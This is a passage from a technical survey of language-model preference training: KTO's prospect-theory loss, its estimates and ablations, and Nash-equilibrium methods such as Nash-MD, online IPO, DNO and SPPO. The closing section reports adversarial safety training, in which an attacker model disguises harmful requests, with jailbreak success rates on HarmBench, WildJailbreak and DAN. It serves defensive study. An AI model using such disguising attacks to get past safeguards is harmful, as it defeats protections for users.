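where $v$ never decreases, $a$ is a non-zero weight, and $Q$ is the distribution of responses that sets the reference point. DPO qualifies, with $v = \log\sigma$ and the rejected response as the only member of $Q$. PPO's loss qualifies too. SLiC does not. When the policy equals the reference model, every log-ratio is zero, so a human-aware loss has the same value whichever model it is, but SLiC's loss varies from model to model.

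The definition requires neither loss aversion nor diminishing sensitivity, so one can infer little about human psychology from membership. Ethayarajh and colleagues explain the name "human-aware" as an analogy with "hardware-aware" software, which benefits from being designed around hardware's limits.

To test whether human-aware losses perform better, the KTO paper compared two of them, DPO and an offline version of PPO, with two other methods, SLiC and conditional SFT, which marks each training response with a token for good or bad. The human-aware losses did at least as well at every model size, but the gap was significant only for models with at least 13 billion parameters. With only two methods on each side, the comparison cannot show whether the gap comes from the structure that human-aware losses share or from other differences between the methods.

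The offline version of PPO sampled no new responses and had no learned reward model. It gave every preferred response a reward of +1 and every rejected response −1, and clipped the ratio of each token's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model to the range 0.25 to 4. It performed as well as DPO on every model except the largest, Llama 30B, where it fell well behind. It was also unstable and sensitive to its settings. Still, training on a crude good-or-bad signal had nearly matched DPO, which led Ethayarajh and colleagues to design a better loss for such signals.

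### The KTO loss

KTO uses the plain log-ratio as $r$ and the KL divergence from the reference model as the reference point:

$$z_0 = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big).$$

Since this is the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses, a response counts as a gain if its log-ratio is higher than that of a typical response from the current policy. Its value depends on the label:

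$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is labelled good} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is labelled bad.} \end{cases}$$

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ (for "desirable" and "undesirable") are both 1 by default. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big],$$

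where $\lambda_y$ is whichever weight applies to the response. In DPO, $\beta$ comes from the KL penalty in the RLHF objective. Here it sets how quickly the value levels off, although in practice it has a similar effect on how far the policy moves.

If a response has a log-ratio of 2, the policy is 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to write it. With $z_0 = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the argument of the logistic function is $0.1 \times 1.5 = 0.15$, and $\sigma(0.15) = 0.537$. The loss is 0.46 if the response has a good label and 0.54 if it has a bad one. If training raises the log-ratio to 12 and $z_0$ stays the same, the loss falls to 0.24 for a good label and rises to 0.76 for a bad one.

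Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the reference point $z_0$ discourages blunt changes to the policy. If training makes a good response more likely by shifting the whole policy, $z_0$ rises along with $r$ and the loss stays the same, so the policy must learn what makes that particular response good. However, the training algorithm treats $z_0$ as a constant when it computes the gradient. The update therefore has no term that directly lowers the KL divergence, whereas the penalty in RLHF does lower it directly. A higher $z_0$ only changes how strongly each example affects the next update.

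### A cheap estimate of the reference point

Computing $z_0$ properly would mean sampling from the policy at every step, which offline methods are meant to avoid. KTO instead pairs each prompt in a small batch with the response to the next prompt, and the last prompt with the first response. It averages the log-ratios of these $m$ mismatched pairs:

$$\hat{z}_0 = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1}|x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{i+1}|x_i)}\right).$$

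Suppose the batch has four prompts, and the mismatched pairs have log-ratios of 1.2, −0.4, 0.9 and 0.3. Their average, 0.5, is the KL estimate for all four examples. Unlike a true KL divergence, this average can be negative, so the formula replaces negative values with zero.

The correctly matched responses would give a worse estimate. People often chose them because they were especially good or bad, so their log-ratios tend to be extreme. The mismatched estimate is also biased. The cut-off pushes it up, while a policy that learns to avoid bad responses after any prompt pushes it down. Ethayarajh and colleagues reply that human reference points are biased too, towards whatever examples come easily to mind. That defence is weak because no labeller judged an answer by comparing it with replies to unrelated questions. A stronger one is that $z_0$ affects only how examples are weighted, so a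 rough value may be good enough.

Developers can skip the estimate and set $z_0 = 0$ if they have already fine-tuned the reference model on the same good responses, because the estimate then soon approaches zero. This saves a pass through the model. For those who do use the estimate, Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for an open-source implementation, recommends processing at least four examples at a time, because the estimate is poor with fewer even if the total batch is large.

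### Weights for good and bad examples

Real feedback is rarely balanced. With $n_D$ good examples and $n_U$ bad ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights so that

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \le \frac{3}{2}.$$

For a dataset with ten bad examples for every good one, this means keeping $\lambda_U$ at 1 and setting $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15. The range comes from experiments. A ratio of 4 to 3 worked best on one mixture of datasets, and 1 to 1 worked best on UltraFeedback. Hugging Face recommends a ratio between those two.

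These settings give good examples at least as much total weight as bad ones, which is the opposite of loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that most benchmarks reward good answers more than they punish bad ones, and that preventing toxic output may require the opposite weighting. KTO also sets the weight by the example's label, whereas prospect theory gives extra weight to any outcome below the reference point. If training has made a good response less likely, KTO still gives it the weight $\lambda_D$. The default method keeps only the reference point and the S-shaped curve from prospect theory.

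### A gradient that fades at both extremes

Let $z = r - z_0$. For a good response, the gradient of the KTO loss is

$$-\lambda_D\, \beta\, \sigma(\beta z)\big(1 - \sigma(\beta z)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x).$$

A bad response has $\lambda_U$ in place of $\lambda_D$ and the opposite sign. The corresponding factor in DPO, for a pair whose log-ratios differ by $z$, is $\beta(1 - \sigma(\beta z))$. KTO multiplies this by a further $\sigma(\beta z)$, which makes a large difference when $z$ is very negative. With $\beta = 0.1$, and leaving out the common factor $\beta$, the weights are:

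| $z$ | KTO, good response | DPO, pair with gap $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| −20 | 0.105 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 20 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Both methods give little weight to examples that the policy has learned well. DPO gives almost full weight to examples where the policy has moved the wrong way, while KTO gives them almost none. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as an advantage of KTO because human feedback is noisy, and a good label on a response that keeps losing probability may be a mistake. But a correct label on a difficult example can look the same, and KTO will then fail to learn from it. To address this, they suggest a lower $\beta$ and more passes over the data. At $\beta = 0.01$, the weight at $z = -50$ is 0.235, close to the maximum.

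The filter depends on how far training has moved a response's probability, so it cannot identify wrong labels at the start, when every example has $z = 0$ and full weight. A mislabelled response loses weight only if training on other examples moves its probability in the direction opposite to its label. At $\beta = 0.1$, the weight halves when $z$ reaches about 17.6 in either direction, a 45-million-fold change in relative probability. Long responses can change that much, as in the Anthropic RLHF run where the average log-ratio passed 25, but a short or cautious training run may never move responses far enough for the filter to have much effect.

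### When labellers disagree

Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a theorem about contradictory preferences. A prompt has two possible responses, A and B. A share $p$ of the recorded comparisons, more than half, favours A and the rest favour B. DPO's optimal policy then satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta} \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}.$$

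With 60% preferring A and $\beta = 0.1$, the first factor is about 58, as in the earlier two-response example. If B is more than 58 times as likely as A under the reference model, B is still more likely at DPO's optimum, even though the majority prefers A. For example, a reference ratio of 100 to 1 leaves B 1.7 times as likely as A.

To apply KTO, they turn each comparison into a good label for the winner and a bad label for the loser. With equal weights $\lambda$, the total loss is

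$$\lambda\Big[1 + (2p - 1)\big(\sigma(u_B) - \sigma(u_A)\big)\Big], \qquad u = \beta(r - z_0).$$

Since $2p - 1$ is positive, raising A and lowering B always reduces this loss when $z_0$ is fixed. The reference model's initial preference for B changes the size of the update but not its direction.

The claim about KTO has become weaker. The main text still has the earlier wording, that the optimal KTO policy "will strictly produce" the majority's choice. The claim in the current appendix is only that a KTO update makes A more likely relative to B, and the proof holds the reference point fixed during the update.

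One objection is that the DPO half of the theorem describes the KL penalty working as designed. The reference model's preferences are meant to affect the result, and $\beta$ sets how much evidence it takes to override them. The labels still had a large effect, since a 60–40 split moved the odds 58-fold towards A. A developer who wants the majority to count for more can lower $\beta$ to 0.05, which raises the factor to about 3,300.

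The theorem still has some merit, because in long responses small differences per token can add up to odds this large, perhaps for reasons of style unrelated to quality. Whether to follow the majority then depends on how much the developer trusts the labels over the reference model.

KTO's gradient on the pair never reaches zero, so unlimited training would push the policy towards producing only A, at any $\beta$, even if just 51% of people preferred it. DPO has this problem when the recorded preferences are unanimous, which was the reason for IPO. KTO also has it when preferences are divided, though training normally stops long before the policy becomes so extreme.

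The same thing happens with labels that never came from pairs. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the labels on a response are good. KTO raises the response's probability if $q\lambda_D > (1-q)\lambda_U$ and lowers it otherwise. With equal weights, the threshold is one half. A response that 55% of people like gets a weaker push than one that 95% like, but the loss sets no lower target for it. In *DPL*, Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025) similarly criticise KTO and related methods for not directly using the diversity in people's judgements. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

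### Tests from 1 to 30 billion parameters

The main experiments used four Pythia models, from 1.4 to 12 billion parameters, and three Llama models, of 7, 13 and 30 billion. The training data combined three public feedback datasets. DPO trained on preference pairs, and KTO trained on the same pairs split into single examples, with preferred responses labelled good and rejected ones bad. This conversion is naive because it labels the worse of two excellent answers as bad. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with the kind of responses SFT would use as targets.

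After SFT, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without SFT, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The Pythia models showed no significant difference. DPO without SFT made answers much longer, and the models tended to ramble and invent whole conversations, while KTO kept the average length about the same. At 13 and 30 billion parameters, KTO alone was competitive with SFT followed by KTO.

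However, skipping SFT can hurt performance on some tasks. In later tests on Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, skipping it raised the AlpacaEval score from 13.0 to 16.6 but lowered the score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 32.4 to 20.4. The two versions also used different values of $\beta$, so skipping SFT may not account for all of these changes.

These comparisons probably understate KTO's performance slightly. All methods used DPO's default learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, but Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually works best at two to ten times DPO's rate. They recommend starting at $5 \times 10^{-6}$, but Hugging Face advises most users not to exceed $10^{-6}$ at $\beta = 0.1$.

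### Zephyr, and what happens when parts are removed

KTO's largest reported gain came from the Zephyr SFT model, which Ethayarajh and colleagues trained for one pass over UltraFeedback. They also removed or changed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. TydiQA tests question answering in several languages, and the average covers six benchmarks, including two that are not shown:

| | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
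|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 | 35.9 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 | 36.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 | 39.9 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 | 39.7 |
| KTO, $z_0 = 0$ | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 | 38.1 |
| KTO, no reference model | 47.5 | 51.6 | 36.8 | 9.7 | 38.8 |
| KTO with DPO's curve ($\log\sigma$) | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 | 36.4 |
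| KTO with a straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 | 33.6 | 10.3 | 29.7 |

Replacing DPO with KTO raised the GSM8K score by 13.5 points but lowered the TydiQA score by 5.3. Every GSM8K score here is a multiple of 0.5, which is consistent with a test of only 200 questions. At that size, the standard error of each score would be about 3.5 points. The gain over DPO is too large to dismiss as noise, but the 4-point drop from removing $z_0$ could easily be due to chance.

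The version with DPO's curve still learns from single labels and has a reference point, yet its average is almost the same as DPO's. Most of KTO's advantage on this dataset therefore seems to come from the S-shaped curve, which gives little weight to examples that the policy has moved the wrong way. With a straight line, no example loses weight, and performance on BIG-Bench Hard falls sharply.

KTO's results also depended on its settings. Lowering $\lambda_D$ to 0.5 cut the BIG-Bench Hard score to 30.5, and doubling it from 1 to 2 cut the GSM8K score to 43.0. Raising $\beta$ to 0.5 reduced the GSM8K score to 45.0, while lowering it to 0.01 left the score at 54.0. The default settings may give rather different results on a new dataset.

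### Does the data need pairs?

When preference pairs are split into single examples, each prompt still has both a good and a bad response, which might help KTO in a way that naturally unpaired feedback would not. Keeping only one response per prompt removes any such advantage. In the Zephyr test, this halved the data and lowered the average score by only 0.2 points.

Ethayarajh and colleagues repeated the test with Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations written and rated by volunteers. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the dataset's own:

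| | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no further training | 52.5 |
| DPO | 60.0 |
| KTO, all responses | 65.2 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 63.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, the official chat model | 62.1 |

Using one response per prompt removed 72% of the training data. The 90% confidence intervals extend three to four points either side, so those for DPO and the one-response version overlap. The result is good evidence that KTO can match DPO without pairs, but weaker evidence that it outperforms DPO.

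Another test on Llama 7B used all the bad examples but as few as 10% of the good ones. With $\lambda_D$ raised to 13.33 to compensate, KTO still outperformed DPO trained on the full data. However, the same paper found that preference training brought almost no gain over SFT alone in models of up to 7 billion parameters, so DPO was a weak baseline at this size.

Human raters also judged the Mistral models on 214 prompts that required no specialist knowledge. KTO trained on all responses beat the dataset's answers 72.9% of the time, compared with 62.1% for DPO. This difference was statistically significant, but the smaller one found with GPT-4 as judge was not.

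Ethayarajh and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the wider gap. They prove that adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt can change the value a person gets, even though it changes neither the Bradley-Terry preferences nor the optimal policy. A method could therefore fit preferences perfectly without maximising human utility. The proof assumes that the reference point stays fixed when the constant is added. But under their own definition of a human-aware loss, the reference point is an average of rewards, so it would rise by the same constant and cancel the effect. Because of this problem, the explanation is weaker evidence for KTO than the human ratings are.

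Single labels could also ease a shortage of usable prompts in iterative training. When an automatic checker marks sampled solutions, DPO has to drop any prompt whose samples are all right or all wrong, and such prompts become more common as the policy improves. KTO can use every sample. A developer can also use ratings with KTO by setting a cut-off between good and bad, and can give extreme scores more weight. For the four Reddit summaries discussed earlier, a cut-off at zero would make three of them good examples and the one with the invented fact a bad example, whereas DPO used only the best and the worst. Ethayarajh and colleagues left online training to future work, and other researchers later built online versions of KTO.

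### Later uses

*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) extends KTO to image generators, with a KL term averaged over all the prompts in the dataset. Hugging Face's KTO implementation handles models that take images as input and models that call external tools.

Hugging Face offers a version of the loss with no KL estimate, for when the good examples are better than the model's usual output. Some users have trained on only good or only bad examples, and Hugging Face advises a conservative learning rate when all the examples are bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO gave results similar to SFT when they used only good examples and a small $\beta$.

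*MR-Align* (2025) builds on KTO to train reasoning models for factual accuracy. It cites KTO's separate treatment of good and bad examples, which makes the loss robust when one kind greatly outnumbers the other.

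## Preferences treated as a two-player game

KTO evaluates each response on its own, and the Bradley-Terry model behind DPO gives each response a single score. Neither can represent circular preferences, where majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. In December 2023, researchers began to drop the score and treat preference training as a game between two policies, each trained to write the response that people prefer to the other's.

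### A cycle that no reward can fit

Suppose 40% of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, 20% rank them B, C, A, and 40% rank them C, A, B. Each rater's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, with 80% preferring A to B, 60% preferring B to C, and 60% preferring C to A. A reward function that agreed with all three majorities would need $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$, which is impossible.

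A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison assigns rewards of 0.27, −0.27 and 0 to A, B and C. It predicts that 57% of people prefer A to C, but 60% prefer C. If the reference model gives each response a probability of 1/3 and $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's optimal policy produces A 93% of the time. A policy that always answered C would beat it in 59% of comparisons.

### The preference game

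Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, look for a policy that no other policy can beat:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that a person prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. One player's payoff is $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ and the other's is the remainder, so they always add up to 1. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Both players face the same choices, so both can use the same equilibrium policy, and each then wins half the time.

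In the example, every response must tie with the equilibrium policy. If that policy gives A, B and C probabilities of $a$, $b$ and $c$, then

$$0.5a + 0.8b + 0.4c = 0.2a + 0.5b + 0.6c = 0.6a + 0.4b + 0.5c = 0.5,$$

which gives $a = 0.2$, $b = 0.2$ and $c = 0.6$.

Munos and colleagues argue that such a mixture suits a divided population better than a policy that always gives one answer. In their example, with three groups of nearly equal size, a tiny change in group sizes makes the reward-maximising policy switch from one response to another, while the equilibrium changes smoothly. But an equilibrium is not always the fairer choice. In the earlier example, 80% of raters put A first or second and 40% put C last, yet the equilibrium policy answers C most often. An equilibrium policy guarantees that no rival can win a majority against it, but it does not necessarily please as many people as possible.

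When preferences contain no cycles, treating them as a game may make no difference. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that if a reward function explains the preferences, the equilibrium is the policy that maximises that reward.

### Average policies and last policies

Swamy and colleagues search for the equilibrium with a method called SPO. The policy generates several responses, a preference model compares every pair, and each response's share of wins becomes its reward for reinforcement learning. This is self-play in a different sense from SPIN's, where the model's own response always loses. SPO needs no separate opponent because the game is symmetric, so two players who started from the same policy would make identical updates. If each round reaches its exact optimum, the update is

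$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{p(y \succ \pi_t)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $p(y \succ \pi_t)$ is the chance that $y$ beats a response from the current policy. Here $\beta$ penalises drift from the previous round's policy.

Swamy and colleagues prove average-iterate convergence, which means that the average of the policies from all rounds approaches the equilibrium. The latest policy need not approach it. In the example, whenever one response becomes common, the response that beats it starts to gain. With $\beta = 0.1$ and equal starting probabilities, the policy gives A a probability of 58% after two rounds, C 97% after seven and B 72% after twelve.

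In fact, exact updates never bring the policy closer to the equilibrium $\pi^*$ in this example. Every response ties with $\pi^*$, so each round changes the KL divergence from $\pi^*$ to the policy by

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{p(y \succ \pi_t)}{\beta}\right)\right] - \frac{1}{2\beta}.$$

The average of $p(y \succ \pi_t)$ over the policy's own responses is ½, and the exponential function is convex, so this change can't be negative.

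A developer could deploy the average policy by storing every round's model and picking one at random for each response, but that is impractical for large language models. Last-iterate convergence is much more useful because the final policy itself approaches the equilibrium.

### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues obtained last-iterate convergence by adding a penalty for drifting from a fixed reference model. In their regularised game, a player's payoff is

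$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

This game has exactly one equilibrium, which satisfies

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{p(y \succ \pi^*)}{\beta}\right).$$

The policy appears on both sides, because the best reply depends on the opponent and the opponent is the same policy.

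Their algorithm, Nash-MD, is a form of mirror descent, an optimisation method that limits how far each step moves. Each round first blends the policy with the reference model, then improves on the blend:

$$\bar{\pi}_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \bar{\pi}_t(y)\, \exp\big(\eta\, p(y \succ \bar{\pi}_t)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The pull towards the reference model damps the circling. With a step size that shrinks as $2/(\beta(t+2))$, the final policy satisfies

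$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_T) \le \frac{8}{\beta^2 (T+1)}.$$

The proof assumes that every response has its own adjustable probability and that win rates and updates are exact. At $\beta = 0.1$, the bound takes about 8,000 rounds to fall below 0.1, so it is of little use for a run of three or four rounds. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves that a related mirror-descent method converges much faster, at a geometric rate, if a certain norm of the preference function is below 1.

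For language models, Munos and colleagues replace the exact update with a policy gradient. The current policy generates one response, a blend of the policy and the reference model generates the other, and a preference model supplies the reward. They tested several blends on summarisation, with PaLM 2 Large as judge. With a reference-model weight of 0.125, Nash-MD's summaries beat those of an RLHF model 59.8% of the time, compared with 48.9% for plain self-play and 14.8% for training only against the SFT model. Including some of the reference model in the blend seemed to help. But they do not claim that Nash-MD is better than RLHF, because Nash-MD used a preference model and RLHF a reward model, and they had not tuned the methods thoroughly.

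*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback* (Munos, Piot and colleagues, 2024) extends Nash-MD to multi-turn settings. In a test with an explicit reward, its method matched reinforcement learning that used the reward directly.

### IPO on the policy's own samples

In March 2024, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* that online IPO can find the equilibrium of the same regularised game. Offline IPO's optimum is the best reply to a fixed opponent, the distribution $\mu$ that supplied the dataset's responses. Online IPO draws both responses from the current policy, and a preference model labels them.

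As in online DPO, the gradient is computed with the sampling distribution held fixed. The loss at each step is therefore the ordinary IPO loss with $\mu$ equal to the current policy. Its gradient is zero only when the policy is the best reply to $\mu$, and therefore to itself, which is the equilibrium condition.

The two methods also move in the same direction before they reach the equilibrium. Write $u(y) = \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$ and $h = u(y_w) - u(y_l)$. Apart from a constant, the IPO loss on a pair is $h^2 - h/\beta$. The average gradients over the policy's own samples are

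$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla h^2] = 4\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[u(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\big], \qquad \mathbb{E}[\nabla h] = 4\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[p(y \succ \pi)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\big].$$

The other terms vanish because $\nabla \log \pi$ averages to zero over the policy's own samples. Combining the two gives

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\frac{4}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\big(p(y \succ \pi) - \beta\, u(y)\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\Big].$$

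Online IPO moves the policy in the same direction as a player who treats the opponent as fixed and tries to increase their own payoff in the regularised game. This result shows where online IPO stops but does not guarantee that it reaches that point.

For the cyclic example, with a uniform reference model, equal numbers of each comparison and $\beta = 0.1$, the exact optima are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
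| DPO | 0.93 | 0.004 | 0.06 |
| Offline IPO | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Online IPO (regularised equilibrium) | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Equilibrium without regularisation | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Offline IPO favours A because A does best against an even mix of responses. Under online IPO, C does better as A becomes more common. Online sampling does not have the same effect on DPO. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the ordinary RLHF solution is still a stationary point of online DPO. Calandriello and colleagues prove that, with only two responses, online DPO and online IPO share a stationary point only when people are evenly split between the two.

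### IPO-MD and the summarisation test

IPO-MD combines the IPO loss with Nash-MD's blend, drawing both responses from a distribution proportional to $\pi^{1-m}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{m}$. At $m = 0$ this is online IPO, and at $m = 1$ the policy trains on responses from the fixed reference model. For any value between, IPO-MD and Nash-MD have the same stopping point, and the blend at that point is the equilibrium of a game with regularisation strength $\beta/(1-m)$. Sampling whole responses from the blend is infeasible, so the researchers mix the two models' scores token by token, which gives a somewhat different distribution.

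Calandriello and colleagues compared the methods on summarising news articles. The policy had 770 million parameters, and a 3-billion-parameter preference model, trained on about 93,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries, supplied the labels. The reinforcement-learning (RL) baseline used a reward model of the same size. PaLM 2 judged 2,000 prompts per comparison, with three training runs of each method. The figures are win rates in per cent, and every method sampled online:

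| | Against DPO | Against Nash-MD | Against RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 60.8 | 62.1 | 79.1 |
| IPO-MD | 60.0 | 60.8 | 77.8 |
| DPO | – | 52.0 | 72.7 |

IPO beat IPO-MD 51.5% of the time, which is within the variation between runs. The comparison with DPO is unusually fair, because both methods used the same preference model and were tuned over the same range of settings. This comparison is good evidence for the IPO loss on this task, but weaker evidence for treating preferences as a game, because Nash-MD seeks the same kind of equilibrium and did slightly worse than DPO. One possible reason is that IPO updates both responses in a pair, while Nash-MD updates only one, which can make its gradient noisier.

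The tuned $\beta$ for online IPO, 1.0, gives another reason for doubt. At that value, the relative odds of any two summaries under the exact equilibrium differ from the SFT model's by a factor of at most $e$, about 2.7. Such a small change could hardly produce a 79% win rate over a tuned RL model. Either training ended far from the equilibrium or the code applied the regularisation differently from the formula.

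### Direct Nash optimisation, SPPO and INPO

Other researchers turned SPO's update into a supervised loss. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, train the policy so that for any two responses

$$\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_t(y')}\right) \approx p(y \succ \pi_t) - p(y' \succ \pi_t).$$

This is IPO's regression target with the latest policy as both opponent and reference model, but the loss is logistic rather than squared. They prove that an exact update beats the previous policy with probability at least $\tfrac12 + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1}\,\|\,\pi_t)$. They call this monotonic improvement, but if preferences are cyclic, a policy can beat its predecessor every round without improving overall.

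*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) introduced SPPO, which sets a separate target for each response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\hat{p}(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac12\Big)\right)^2\right].$$

A preference model compares the sampled responses with one another to estimate each one's win rate $\hat{p}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a response that wins 80% of its comparisons has a target log-ratio of 3, so the policy should become about 20 times as likely to write it. The constant ½ replaces a normalising term that would take a lot of computation to estimate, so the probabilities implied by the targets may not sum to 1. In the first round of the cyclic example, the probabilities of the three responses would sum to 1.15.

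*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* presents INPO, another online algorithm in which the policy plays against itself to approximate the Nash policy. Like SPO, it uses no-regret learning, a family of methods whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight.

| Method | Each round | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | RL with the share of wins as reward | Average policy converges | No-regret optimiser, convex set of policies |
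| Nash-MD | Improves on a blend of policy and reference | Last policy converges | Separate probability for each response, exact updates |
| Online IPO | IPO loss on the policy's own pairs | Stops only at the regularised equilibrium | Independent samples from the policy, exact average gradient |
| Direct Nash optimisation | Fits differences in win rate | Average policy converges | Model can represent each target, samples cover the relevant responses |
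| SPPO | Fits each response's win rate | Average policy converges | Model can represent each exact update |

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on simulated control tasks rather than language models. On a task with cyclic preferences, SPO consistently found the equilibrium, while the reward-model method always settled on a single choice.

Rosset and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Orca-2.5, in three rounds on prompts from UltraFeedback. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 7.0% to 25.0%, compared with 18.2% for offline DPO and 16.1% for their own version of SPIN. With length control, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers, it scored 22.6%, against 19.5% for offline DPO. A larger run of six rounds, with about ten times as many prompts, reached 33.1% with length control, but its MT-Bench score barely changed, from 6.88 to 6.97.

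These gains are little evidence for the value of the game formulation because, as Rosset and colleagues acknowledge, the practical version of direct Nash optimisation is iterative DPO. GPT-4-Turbo scored five responses from the policy and one of its own on a six-point scale, and the researchers built pairs from responses with clearly different scores. Scores put responses in order, so pairs built from one set of scores can't form a cycle. The experiment also had no iterative DPO baseline that used the same labels but built pairs more simply.

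SPPO's practical weakness is the preference model that labels its responses, typically the 0.4-billion-parameter PairRM. *RSPO* (2025) warns that several rounds can carry the policy far from the reference model, where PairRM may be wrong, and adds a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. *S-SPPO* (2026) argues that the win-rate margins are poorly calibrated and adjusts them according to how similar in meaning the two responses are. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the two-player game to image generators.

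### How often do preferences form cycles?

Swamy and colleagues cite psychological evidence that individuals sometimes have cyclic preferences, and argue that pooled preferences are likely to contain cycles even if no individual's do. They also point to frequent disagreement between annotators. But disagreement about a pair is not a cycle, and a reward function can represent any split between two responses short of unanimity.

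It is not known how often cycles occur in language-model feedback, partly because most datasets could not reveal them. Finding a cycle requires many people's judgements on at least three responses to the same prompt, while a typical dataset has one pair of responses with one label. A ranking by a single person, such as an InstructGPT labeller, cannot contain a cycle because it puts the responses in order from best to worst.

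If three people ranked three responses at random, their majority votes would form a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or 5.6%. Shared tastes should make cycles rarer, while more responses give more opportunities for them.

The trained policies in Munos and colleagues' summarisation test formed a cycle. RLHF beat self-play 51.1% of the time, self-play beat one version of Nash-MD 50.1% of the time, and that version beat RLHF 50.1% of the time. These margins are so small that the cycle could easily be noise.

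### Adversarial safety training

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) used the IPO-MD loss in a different game. An attacker model rewrites harmful and harmless requests, and a defender model answers them. For harmful requests, a judge prefers the answer that better redirects the user to safe information. For harmless ones, it prefers the more helpful answer. The attacker has the opposite goals, so it tries to make harmful requests look harmless and harmless ones look harmful. Because the two models have different roles and their payoffs do not sum to a constant, the symmetric preference game's guarantees do not apply.

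The researchers also trained a version with the DPO loss. Both versions generate responses from a moving average of recent model weights, which stands in for IPO-MD's blend. The results for Qwen2.5-7B include attack success rates on three safety tests, where lower is better, and Arena-Hard scores, where higher is better:

| | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 55.5 |
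| IPO-MD loss | 4.7 | 7.8 | 13.0 | 64.4 |
| DPO loss | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 61.3 |
| DPO loss, responses from the current policy | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 | 60.6 |
| DPO loss, judge scores each response separately | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 | 56.3 |

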